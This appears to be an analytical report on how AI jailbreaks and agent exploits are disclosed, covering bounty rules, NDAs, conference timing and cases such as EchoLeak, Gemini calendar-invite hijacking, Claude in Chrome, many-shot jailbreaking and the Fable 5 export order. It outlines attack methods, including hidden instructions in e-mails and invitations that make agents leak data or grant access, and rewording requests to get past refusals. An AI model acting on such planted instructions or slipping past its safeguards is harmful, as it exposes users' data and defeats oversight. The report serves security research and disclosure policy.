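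0DIN's rule for duplicate reports puts less pressure on researchers to be first than the usual bounty rule does. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, 0DIN splits the money between them. Someone who reports a $5,000 flaw six days late still gets $2,500, so they can spend a few of those days checking the result. For minor flaws, the second finder gets half the full price and the third gets a fifth. 0DIN's records of duplicates could help show how often people independently find the same jailbreak, which would help in deciding how long an embargo should last.

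Researchers can first send 0DIN a short summary, and 0DIN aims to reply within three business days with a likely price. It then takes about two weeks to check the full report, and contacts the developer only after reaching an agreement with the researcher. The developer may therefore hear about the flaw some weeks later than if the researcher had written directly, though 0DIN may be better at finding the right person to tell.

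0DIN gives the maker of an application up to 120 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but sets no deadline for flaws in models. It publishes a model flaw only after deciding, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models. The researcher's contract requires silence until publication, so if a jailbreak works on four companies' models and one company never blocks it, the details could stay secret for years.

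0DIN may also benefit commercially from this delay. It offers a hosted scanner that tests models for known weaknesses and a real-time feed of information about new ones, and these products are worth more if they include attacks that competitors have not seen. But the scanner also gives 0DIN a reason to run old attacks on new models, which academic conferences rarely reward. 0DIN wrote in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that eleven jailbreaks in its collection worked on Fable 5 before another researcher's attack on the model became famous.

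Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests instead. One opened on 20 October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants tried to hijack agents in simulated environments with hidden instructions. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November.

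The weekly releases probably discouraged hoarding, because nobody could prepare an attack on a scenario that did not exist yet. But anyone who discovered a general technique in September still had a reason to save it for the contest. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, for vetted people who sign NDAs.

### Who gains from a bounty

Bounties and prizes buy a lot of testing for little money. In early 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past eight levels of safeguards in about a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to do it with several different ones. It paid four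 teams a total of $55,000, or about 18 cents per exchange and $162 per participant, not counting the cost of running the contest.

The average participant earned little. In Anthropic's earlier test with ten forbidden questions, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype. Anthropic's 2024 programme offered up to $15,000. If one of the 183 had won that amount, the group would have averaged less than $5 an hour.

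Most people who enter must therefore want something besides the money, such as practice, amusement or a reputation. An NDA removes much of the chance to build a reputation, so a company that insists on secrecy should expect to pay more or attract fewer people. This trade-off may matter more as attacks become harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people now have both the skill and the inclination to attack the leading models. A lawyer from Melbourne performed best in Gray Swan's first contest.

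### One researcher, three choices

Suppose that on 1 March an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak that makes a fictional company's chatbot help with both biology and hacking. The company runs a confidential bounty like OpenAI's and an open programme like Anthropic's. The researcher estimates a 60% chance of being admitted to the bounty and, if admitted, a 50% chance that the company will decide the jailbreak qualifies.

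| | Confidential bounty | Open programme | Public post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 30% chance of $50,000 | None | None |
| Company learns of it | 22 March, after the application | 2 March | 2 March, with everyone else |
| Publication | Perhaps never | 1 June, by agreement | 2 March |
| Credit | Little that the researcher can show | A paper or talk in June | Immediate attention |
| Legal risk | Low, unless the researcher breaks the NDA | Low within the rules | Highest |

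The bounty is worth $15,000 on average, but there is a 30% chance that the researcher signs the NDA, gets no money and cannot publish. In the remaining 40% of cases, the company rejects the application, and the researcher can take the jailbreak to the open programme three weeks late.

Applying for the bounty therefore means giving up a 60% chance of publishing for an average of $15,000, which is a good deal only if the researcher values publication at less than $25,000. A consultant with plenty of clients might take it, but a doctoral student looking for a job might not. Someone who valued publication at $50,000 would need a bounty of $100,000 to be equally happy with either choice.

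If the NDA expired 90 days after a fix, the researcher would not have to choose between money and credit. The bounty would then attract more academics at no extra cost to the company.

Posting a jailbreak publicly appeals mainly to someone who wants attention quickly or expects the company to ignore a report. It is the worst choice for everyone else, because attackers learn of the jailbreak before the company can block it.

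### The argument over confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, especially when a jailbreak helps with biological weapons and the public cannot protect itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are among the strongest critics of the current agreements, accept that early publication could lead to serious harm.

Keeping even a resolved jailbreak secret makes some sense too, because attackers may be able to alter it to get past a retrained classifier. Bounties also give outsiders access to things that are not public, such as the unreleased classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 programme. A company would be unwise to share these without a confidentiality agreement.

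Developers also have to compete with criminals for researchers' findings. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, and has argued that without well-paid channels some people may sell their findings on the black market. This is a strong argument for paying researchers but a weaker one for preventing them from publishing, since criminal buyers are unlikely to offer them a chance to present their work publicly.

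Critics mainly object that the agreements cover far more than dangerous details. A researcher who signs one may be unable to tell the public that a jailbreak existed, even after it is fixed and without revealing how it worked. It is also unclear whether the researcher may warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially without a guarantee of payment. When OpenAI advertised its biological bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News objected that people would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions.

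Anthropic's own disclosure practice supports the critics. When its models discover flaws in other people's software, Anthropic sets a deadline for publication, and if a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, it aims to refer the matter to an outside coordinator. Participants in its weapon bounty have no such deadline and no outside body to contact. Jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently, which makes the difference in deadlines defensible but does not explain why a researcher whose report goes unanswered should have nowhere else to take it.

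Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened its hacking programme because of government pressure, rather than because hacking is less dangerous than biology. A simpler reason may be that openness does more good when potential victims can act on the news. Both explanations could be true, and neither is a reason to stop participants in the weapon bounties from privately warning a rival developer.

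The two critics propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could tell governments and other affected developers immediately and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. In the longer run, the critics want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade jailbreaks. They also ask for published figures on how many jailbreaks come in and how long each takes to fix. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy speeds up repairs or only limits bad publicity.

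## Agent exploits and the security conference calendar

Agent exploits are the AI flaws most like ordinary software bugs. The agent is a product with permission to read a mailbox or open files, and the victim is the person or company that gave it that permission. The developer can often fix the product on its own servers, without users installing anything. An embargo therefore has a good chance of ending with a fix, although the fix usually stops one attack and doesn't solve prompt injection in general.

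Many of the people who find flaws in AI agents work for security companies, which need customers and press coverage more than academic papers. The best places to get both are Black Hat and DEF CON, the security conferences held in Las Vegas in August.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the startup Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's e-mails, files and chats. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, let an attacker steal confidential data by sending an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail, follow the instructions and leak the data, without the employee clicking on anything.

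*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several defences. The e-mail read like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier missed it. Copilot then put the stolen data in an image's web address, in a format that its link filter did not recognise. The user's browser loaded images automatically but only from approved addresses, so the attack went through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

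Only the first step depended on the language model's inability to tell data from instructions. The other steps exploited flaws in conventional software that programmers know how to fix. Fixing the link filter would have broken the chain, at least until someone found another flaw.

Even so, the repair took months. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found more problems in May. Gruss thought five months was "on the (very) high side" and said it had taken time to involve the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Aim published on 11 June, and Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

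An earlier warning would have done little for those customers. Ravia (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, as far as Aim knew, no setting or change in behaviour could have prevented the attack. The only protection was to stop using Copilot. But Aim also suspected that other companies' agents had similar flaws, and hoped its article would make those companies "wake up". Unless Aim warned them privately, they also had to wait until June to learn of the attack.

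### Three repairs to Gemini

Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did not eliminate prompt injection in general. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI believes such attacks may never be fully solved.

On 22 February 2025 Nassi, Cohen and Yair, two academics and a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, reported to Google that a calendar invitation could hijack its assistant, Gemini. If the user asked about the week's events, instructions in the invitation's title could make Gemini delete appointments, start a video call or open the windows of a connected home. Google asked for 90 days, then added a classifier, stricter checks on links and more requests for the user's confirmation. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and concluded that the new defences could reduce the risk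 to between very low and medium.

The attack became public on 6 August. Eleven days later, Or Yair of SafeBreach reported a way around the defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how messages from WhatsApp, Slack and other apps could carry the instructions. The old technique now failed every time, apparently because Google checked whether the user had agreed to an action. Yair therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user would not notice, so that an innocent "yes" counted as consent. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier had stopped this technique too.

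In January 2026 another company, Miggo, revealed a new calendar attack that had worked despite the earlier fixes. Android Authority reported that Google added further protections. Each fix blocked a working attack and forced the next attacker to find a new method, but none ruled out further attacks.

### Las Vegas in August

Black Hat and DEF CON are large security conferences held in Las Vegas within days of each other every August. Black Hat is more commercial, with company booths alongside the talks, and DEF CON grew out of hacker gatherings. A talk at either puts a finding in front of journalists, employers and potential customers in the same week.

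A researcher who wants to speak at a conference on 6 August and give the developer 90 days has to report the flaw by 8 May. This helps explain why CERT/CC sees more reports in the months before big conferences. Someone who finds a flaw in June has to shorten the embargo, publish elsewhere or wait 14 months for the following year's August conference.

The conference date can also lengthen an embargo. Google's 90 days for the calendar attack ended on 23 May 2025, but OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) dates the public reports to 6 August, 75 days later. The researchers presented the attack at Black Hat that year, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026), and posted their full paper, *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, 2025), on 16 August.

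The extra weeks protected users if Google was still working on its defences in June and July, but only delayed the news if it had finished by May. Tom's Hardware noted that Google described its defences in a June blog post, but that it was unclear when they had come into use.

### Exploits as advertising

A famous exploit also advertises the security company that found it. Ravia's article on EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own product to readers who want to protect themselves. Aurascape reported a ChatGPT flaw on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. In its press release, Aurascape quoted its head of marketing and said its customers had been safe even before the patch. Radware announced a ChatGPT exploit in January 2026 and scheduled a webinar about it for the 20th, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT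 User Steal Data*.

The Israeli company Zenity did all of this on a larger scale. During Black Hat in August 2026, it announced $125 million in new funding, launched a free service for testing agents' add-ons, and demonstrated attacks on leading AI browsers. If such a company agrees to a developer's request to delay disclosure by two weeks, it loses an audience that won't return for a year.

Publicity also gives companies a reason to fund useful research. Aim's team spent about three months looking for flaws in Copilot, and few bounty hunters could afford to work that long without knowing whether they would find anything. Finders who hope for publicity don't always rush to disclose, either. Aim believed it had found the first attack of its kind, but it waited for Microsoft to finish the fix even though a rival might have published first.

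Publicity probably has a stronger influence on how companies describe a flaw. Zenity, which sells protection for agents, says that the weakness in AI browsers is structural. OpenAI's own pessimism about prompt injection supports that view, but Zenity benefits if customers believe that developers can't fix the problem themselves.

### Two campaigns in August 2025

Zenity (2025) had also revealed a collection of exploits it named AgentFlayer at the previous year's Black Hat. They affected ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and the coding tool Cursor, among others. In a demonstration on Gemini, a user asked for a customer's bank account and received the attacker's account number instead.

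By then OpenAI and Microsoft had patched the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws. Zenity told SecurityWeek that the vendors had marked the rest as "won't fix". SecurityWeek later added a company statement saying newly deployed defences "fix this type of issue". It is unclear whether the talk prompted the new defences or only the statement.

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, published roughly one vulnerability report a day throughout August 2025. The blog's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) gave two reasons for the series. The public could learn from the many flaws that vendors had already fixed, and publication might encourage vendors who had not responded to act.

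Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts on more than a dozen products, most of them coding agents. Two titles describe a flaw as fixed, and two others include a CVE number. The list doesn't give dates for reports or fixes, so it doesn't show how many vendors acted before August or how many acted because of it. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper on the project, describes vendor responses ranging from rapid fixes with CVE numbers to late fixes or none.

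The daily format probably delayed some reports, because a flaw that a vendor fixed in June had to wait for its scheduled day. But the series also showed similar exploits in more than a dozen products, which suggest a shared design problem, while a single exploit can look like one company's carelessness. Halfway through the month, Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread these flaws still were.

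### A refusal and some quick fixes in 2026

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on websites for the user. Zenity Labs writes in *Claude in Chrome* that it publicly warned of the risks when the extension came out. It sent Anthropic working attacks in December 2025 and January 2026. In one, a user asked Claude to summarise recent e-mails, and hidden text in one of the e-mails led Claude to give a stranger access to the user's inbox and files.

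Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", a label bounty programmes use for reports they find useful but do not treat as vulnerabilities. Zenity also told OpenAI in January about an attack on its AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and OpenAI acknowledged the report. Both products were still unpatched when Zenity published the attacks during Black Hat in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

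CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity notified five companies about its browser research before publishing. Some fixed the flaws and others regarded the behaviour as intended. The second view has some merit, because an AI browser exists to read pages and act on them across the sites where its user is logged in, and the attack on Atlas relied on that ability. Anthropic also advises users to start with trusted sites and to expect some risk from prompt injection. But someone who has read this general advice may still not realise that asking for a summary of their e-mails could expose every file in their Google Drive.

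Anthropic reacted very differently to another flaw in the same extension. The security company Koi reported on 26 December 2025 that a malicious page could hijack Claude as soon as a user visited it, because of how the extension handled messages from a trusted web address. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, Anthropic assessed the report within 24 hours and fixed the flaw by 15 January, 20 days after the report. The flaw Koi found came from an identifiable coding mistake, whereas Zenity's attack used the extension much as Anthropic had designed it.

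OpenAI responded even faster to AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's tool for building agents. If an employee clicked a prepared link, an attacker could create an agent with that employee's access to company data. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* says that Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and that OpenAI replied within a day and fixed it within four days by removing a parameter from the link. The attack used an old web security trick, in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. The Hacker News covered the flaw on 24 July, shortly before Black Hat.

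Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, took longer to fix. Zenity reported on 22 October 2025 that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. According to Particle News, a first fix came on 23 January 2026, which Zenity got around, and a second on 13 February. Zenity (2026) published the attack on 3 March, then included Comet in its Black Hat talk that summer. A security company can therefore disclose a flaw promptly and still get a second round of publicity in August.

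### The government's test of ChatGPT Agent

The quickest repair came after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

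CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI published its account on 12 September. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed on 25 September and referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

CAISI had early access to the product and was already working with OpenAI, so it did not have to find the right contact or prove that it was serious. Microsoft lost time on EchoLeak working out who should handle it. CAISI also had no product to sell or conference slot to fill. But these advantages may matter less than the type of flaw. Both flaws CAISI found were conventional software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fixed AgentForger almost as quickly after a report through its ordinary disclosure programme.

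### Did the fixes come before August?

The table compares the cases in order of publication. The figures in brackets count from the first report.

| Flaw | Reported | Developer's reply | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Accepted | May 2025 (90–150 days) | 11 June 2025 (131–161 days) |
| Calendar invitations in Gemini | 22 February 2025 | Asked for 90 days | Before publication | 6 August 2025 (165 days) |
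| AgentFlayer, several products | – | Some accepted, others "won't fix" | Two products before publication | 6 August 2025 |
| Rehberger's daily reports | – | From quick fixes to silence | Some | August 2025 |
| ChatGPT Agent, found by CAISI | July 2025 | Accepted | Within one business day | 12 September 2025 (43–73 days) |
| Calendar invitations in Comet | 22 October 2025 | Accepted | 13 February 2026 (114 days) | 3 March 2026 (132 days) |
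| App notifications in Gemini | 17 August 2025 | Accepted | By 14 November 2025 (89 days) | 3 June 2026 (290 days) |
| AgentForger in ChatGPT | 4 June 2026 | Acknowledged within a day | 8 June 2026 (4 days) | 24 July 2026 (50 days) |
| Claude in Chrome, found by Zenity | December 2025 | "Informative" | Not before publication | August 2026 (7–8 months) |
| ChatGPT Atlas | January 2026 | Acknowledged | Not before publication | August 2026 (6–7 months) |

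When developers agreed that a flaw needed fixing, they fixed it before publication in every case with known dates. The August talks did not cut these repairs short, but they did expose flaws that developers had refused to fix or left open. By then, the developers of Claude in Chrome and Atlas had known about the flaws in their products for at least six months.

An approaching talk can still speed up a repair. Google said it set "aggressive timelines" for the calendar flaw and accelerated work already under way to prepare for the disclosure. This is good evidence, because a company has little reason to admit that outside pressure changed its priorities. Evidence that a talk forced a reluctant developer to act afterwards is much weaker. SecurityWeek added a statement about new defences to its AgentFlayer article, which might be an example, but the timing could be a coincidence.

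These cases are not a representative sample of agent exploits. Finders like to publicise dramatic attacks, and the sample omits flaws that developers fixed but nobody wrote about. This makes different companies' timings hard to compare, though the contrast between the two Claude flaws is more informative because the product and the developer were the same.

The finders also waited to publish after the flaws were fixed, for less than six weeks with EchoLeak and almost seven months with the Gemini notification flaw. Users of a hosted assistant have no patch to install, so a long wait helps them only if attackers could adapt the published method or use it on another product. Both are real possibilities with prompt injection, but seven months is a long time to leave people unaware that strangers could have controlled their assistant.

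### CVE numbers and silent fixes

Many agent exploits never get a CVE number, which would at least give users a public record of the flaw. OpenAI generally assigns the numbers to flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its servers, so AgentForger would not normally qualify. The two CVE numbers in the titles of Rehberger's posts are for flaws in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which programmers run on their own computers and may need to update.

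Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711 even though customers didn't need to do anything. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft published the notice purely for transparency. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* lists only a dash for the affected version. OpenAI's rule makes sense if the CVE list is there to tell people what to update, but Microsoft's approach is better for customers who want to know whether they were exposed in the past.

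Without such a notice, ordinary users don't know there is anything to ask about, and even the finder may not know when a flaw has been fixed. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, by Tenable, records that Tenable reported a data leak in Gemini on 16 April 2025 and had to ask Google for updates three times. Google paid a bounty on 12 June and announced the fix on 18 June, 63 days after the report.

Delayed disclosure matters because a server-side fix stops future attacks but does not reveal past ones. EchoLeak's hidden instructions could tell Copilot not to mention the malicious e-mail, so a victim might have noticed nothing. A company that keeps its logs for 90 days and started looking for signs of EchoLeak when Aim published on 11 June could search back to 13 March, but its records from January and February would be gone. It would have no relevant logs left for the Gemini notification flaw, which Google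 had fixed by November and SafeBreach published in June. A short notice on the day of the fix, with the dates of exposure and no technical details, would let customers check while they still have the logs.

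## How jailbreaks have been disclosed

Developers usually hear about an agent exploit before the public does, but the order varies more with jailbreaks. Academics have often warned companies first, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many finders post their jailbreaks on X rather than accept a developer's non-disclosure agreement. In June 2026, one finding went from a company's researchers to the White House, and users worldwide lost access to a new model the next day.

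### Warning other companies before publishing

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had written a program that searches for a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes a model comply when a user adds it to a forbidden request. The search requires access to a model's parameters, so they ran it on open-weight models. The strings it found often also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

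The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but the paper does not say how long before. The companies could block the exact strings in the paper, but the researchers also released their code, which let anyone generate new ones. A longer embargo would have helped only if the companies could have used the time to defend against the whole method, and in 2023 nobody knew a reliable way to do that.

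Zou and colleagues argued that the method was simple and resembled earlier published work, and that any determined team could develop it. The paper also made its authors well known. Three of them, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, later founded Gray Swan, which now runs contests in attacking AI models.

Anthropic faced a similar decision as a developer with *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which describes an attack that fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, then asks the real question. For example, a pupil using an AI homework tutor meant to give only hints could paste in 200 made-up exchanges in which a tutor gives the answer, then ask their own question. The attack worked better with more examples, and it became practical because developers had greatly increased how much text their models could read at once.

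Anthropic briefed other developers in confidence before it published the attack in April 2024, though it did not say how much notice it gave them. It had also added some defences to its own systems. In one test, checking and altering prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Anthropic published the attack because it wanted other researchers to help find a better defence, and because it expected someone else to discover the attack soon, since shorter versions were already known. It also argued that models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, so this was a good time to work on the problem. That last argument was reasonable in 2024, but it is a much weaker reason to publish a jailbreak now that Anthropic considers the hacking skills of its strongest models too dangerous for general release.

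Both publications relied on a prediction that attackers would find the method anyway. This is a better argument than the common excuse that a rival research group is about to publish, because it concerns the people who would do the harm. But the authors had an interest in believing the prediction, and neither paper could give a numerical estimate of how soon it would come true.

### An unanswered report to xAI

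Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak began by accident in September 2025, during work to generate artificial examples of misbehaving AI agents for training systems that detect such behaviour. It took only two or three hours of changes to turn the prompt for producing these examples into a jailbreak. About three days later, Barton-Cooper had confirmed that the jailbreak worked on three of four leading models.

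The e-mail to xAI followed in October. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it included screenshots of several very harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent an automated reply, and nobody followed it up.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that has acknowledged a report will also find it harder to claim ignorance. But this is speculation about motives, and outsiders would see much the same silence if a company's safety team were understaffed.

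xAI may have acted on the report despite its silence. When Barton-Cooper tested the company's models again in 2026, they resisted the jailbreak much better, though xAI may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. A finder who can't tell whether the company acted on the report has no good way to judge whether publication is safe. Barton-Cooper eventually published a general account and withheld the prompt, partly because models from several other companies were still vulnerable.

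Despite the secrecy, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator independently used a similar approach against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 not long after Barton-Cooper's discovery. One case cannot establish how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered, but it shows that a report may achieve little if the developer ignores it. Secrecy gives the developer time to respond, but other people keep looking for the same weakness during that time.

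### Pliny's attack on Fable 5

The pseudonymous Pliny usually posts jailbreaks openly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Pliny soon announced on X that the model had been "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny had used several AI agents to write the prompts. The X post included screenshots of the model's answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released what appeared to be the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that set its tone and rules.

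Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The company told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained general, publicly available information. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but Anthropic's main protection against dangerous requests is a set of classifiers that run separately from the model. The company reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had got past the classifiers to obtain dangerous material.

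Pliny and Anthropic were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak". If refusal training counts as a safeguard, Pliny did get past one. Anthropic reserved the word "jailbreak" for attacks that defeat its core protections and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Its definition is better for deciding what to fix first, but it also lets a company say that nobody has jailbroken its model even when users can make the model break its own rules.

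Because the claim was posted publicly, Anthropic saw it no earlier than anyone else, but the company could examine the evidence at once. Outsiders could see both the claim and the reply within days, though they could not settle the dispute from screenshots. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may be why some of the answers did not come from Fable 5.

### From Amazon to the White House

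Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards against hacking. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, began testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to get information about software vulnerabilities that the safeguards were supposed to block.

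| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells senior officials about the finding. |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. (Eastern Time) | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order restricting both models under export controls. |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline for everyone. |
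| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns. |

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged Jassy to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In that conversation, Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

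Other accounts make the warning sound less accidental. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called officials to share its report, and at least five other companies also called them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

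These differences matter for judging Amazon's conduct because a company that answers a government's question has less choice about timing than one that volunteers a warning. Exactly when Amazon contacted Anthropic is also unclear. If Amazon's researchers began testing on release day, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the government knew.

The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down completely.

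The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials described the order as a last resort after hours of pleading, according to a Politico account cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Another told Fortune that the company had received no warning of a national security problem before the 90-minute deadline.

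Both sides may be describing the same conversations. Amodei argued that the technique was narrow and that other models could do the same things. An official who wanted the model offline could easily have heard this as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was still discussing the evidence.

Amazon's report also came when Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its models, and after officials had objected to a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that suspicions about a China-linked group also contributed to the order. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how the government would react to the same technical report about another company.

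### Was it a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security advises on handling vulnerabilities, read Amazon's unpublished report at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the report's experiment. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked to. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

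A repair contains information about the flaw. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, as *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. A test used to show that the repair works can reveal even more. It may trigger the flaw in the old version but not in the new one, so it may need little further work to become an attack.

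Amazon's researchers documented the technique as a jailbreak that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. That description had some basis, because Fable 5 had refused a request and then supplied much of the same information when the researchers reworded it. Anthropic later confirmed that, in one instance, the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

The small scale of the demonstration did little to reassure the government. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They were also more worried about Fable 5 than about weaker models because it had the same underlying abilities as Mythos. An official told Axios that no other model on the market reached that level. On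 this view, a minor bypass could be an early sign of a major one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow and said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. Anthropic tested this claim more fully over the next two weeks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models could write the same demonstration of an attack.

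Anthropic explains the result by saying that its classifiers block more than it considers dangerous. It deliberately makes them block many harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's researchers got requests within this margin past the classifiers, but not dangerous ones.

Anthropic's own list of cyber safeguards slightly complicates this defence. In it, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, but says that Fable 5 should block exploit development and automatic exploit generation. The single demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but it seems to fall into the second category, which the classifiers were meant to stop.

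Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that the technique was not a bypass at all, because Fable 5 was doing useful work. People who defend software need a model to find flaws, repair them and write tests. Moussouris said that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour without making the model worse for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is good evidence of how much they valued such models, but weaker evidence about the finding itself, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

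Amazon found a jailbreak under the broad definition, which counts any prompt that gets past a safeguard. The available tests support Anthropic's claim that it was minor. Most of the dispute was about how severe the jailbreak was and whether a government should remove a product from the market over a weakness that every comparable product has.

### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

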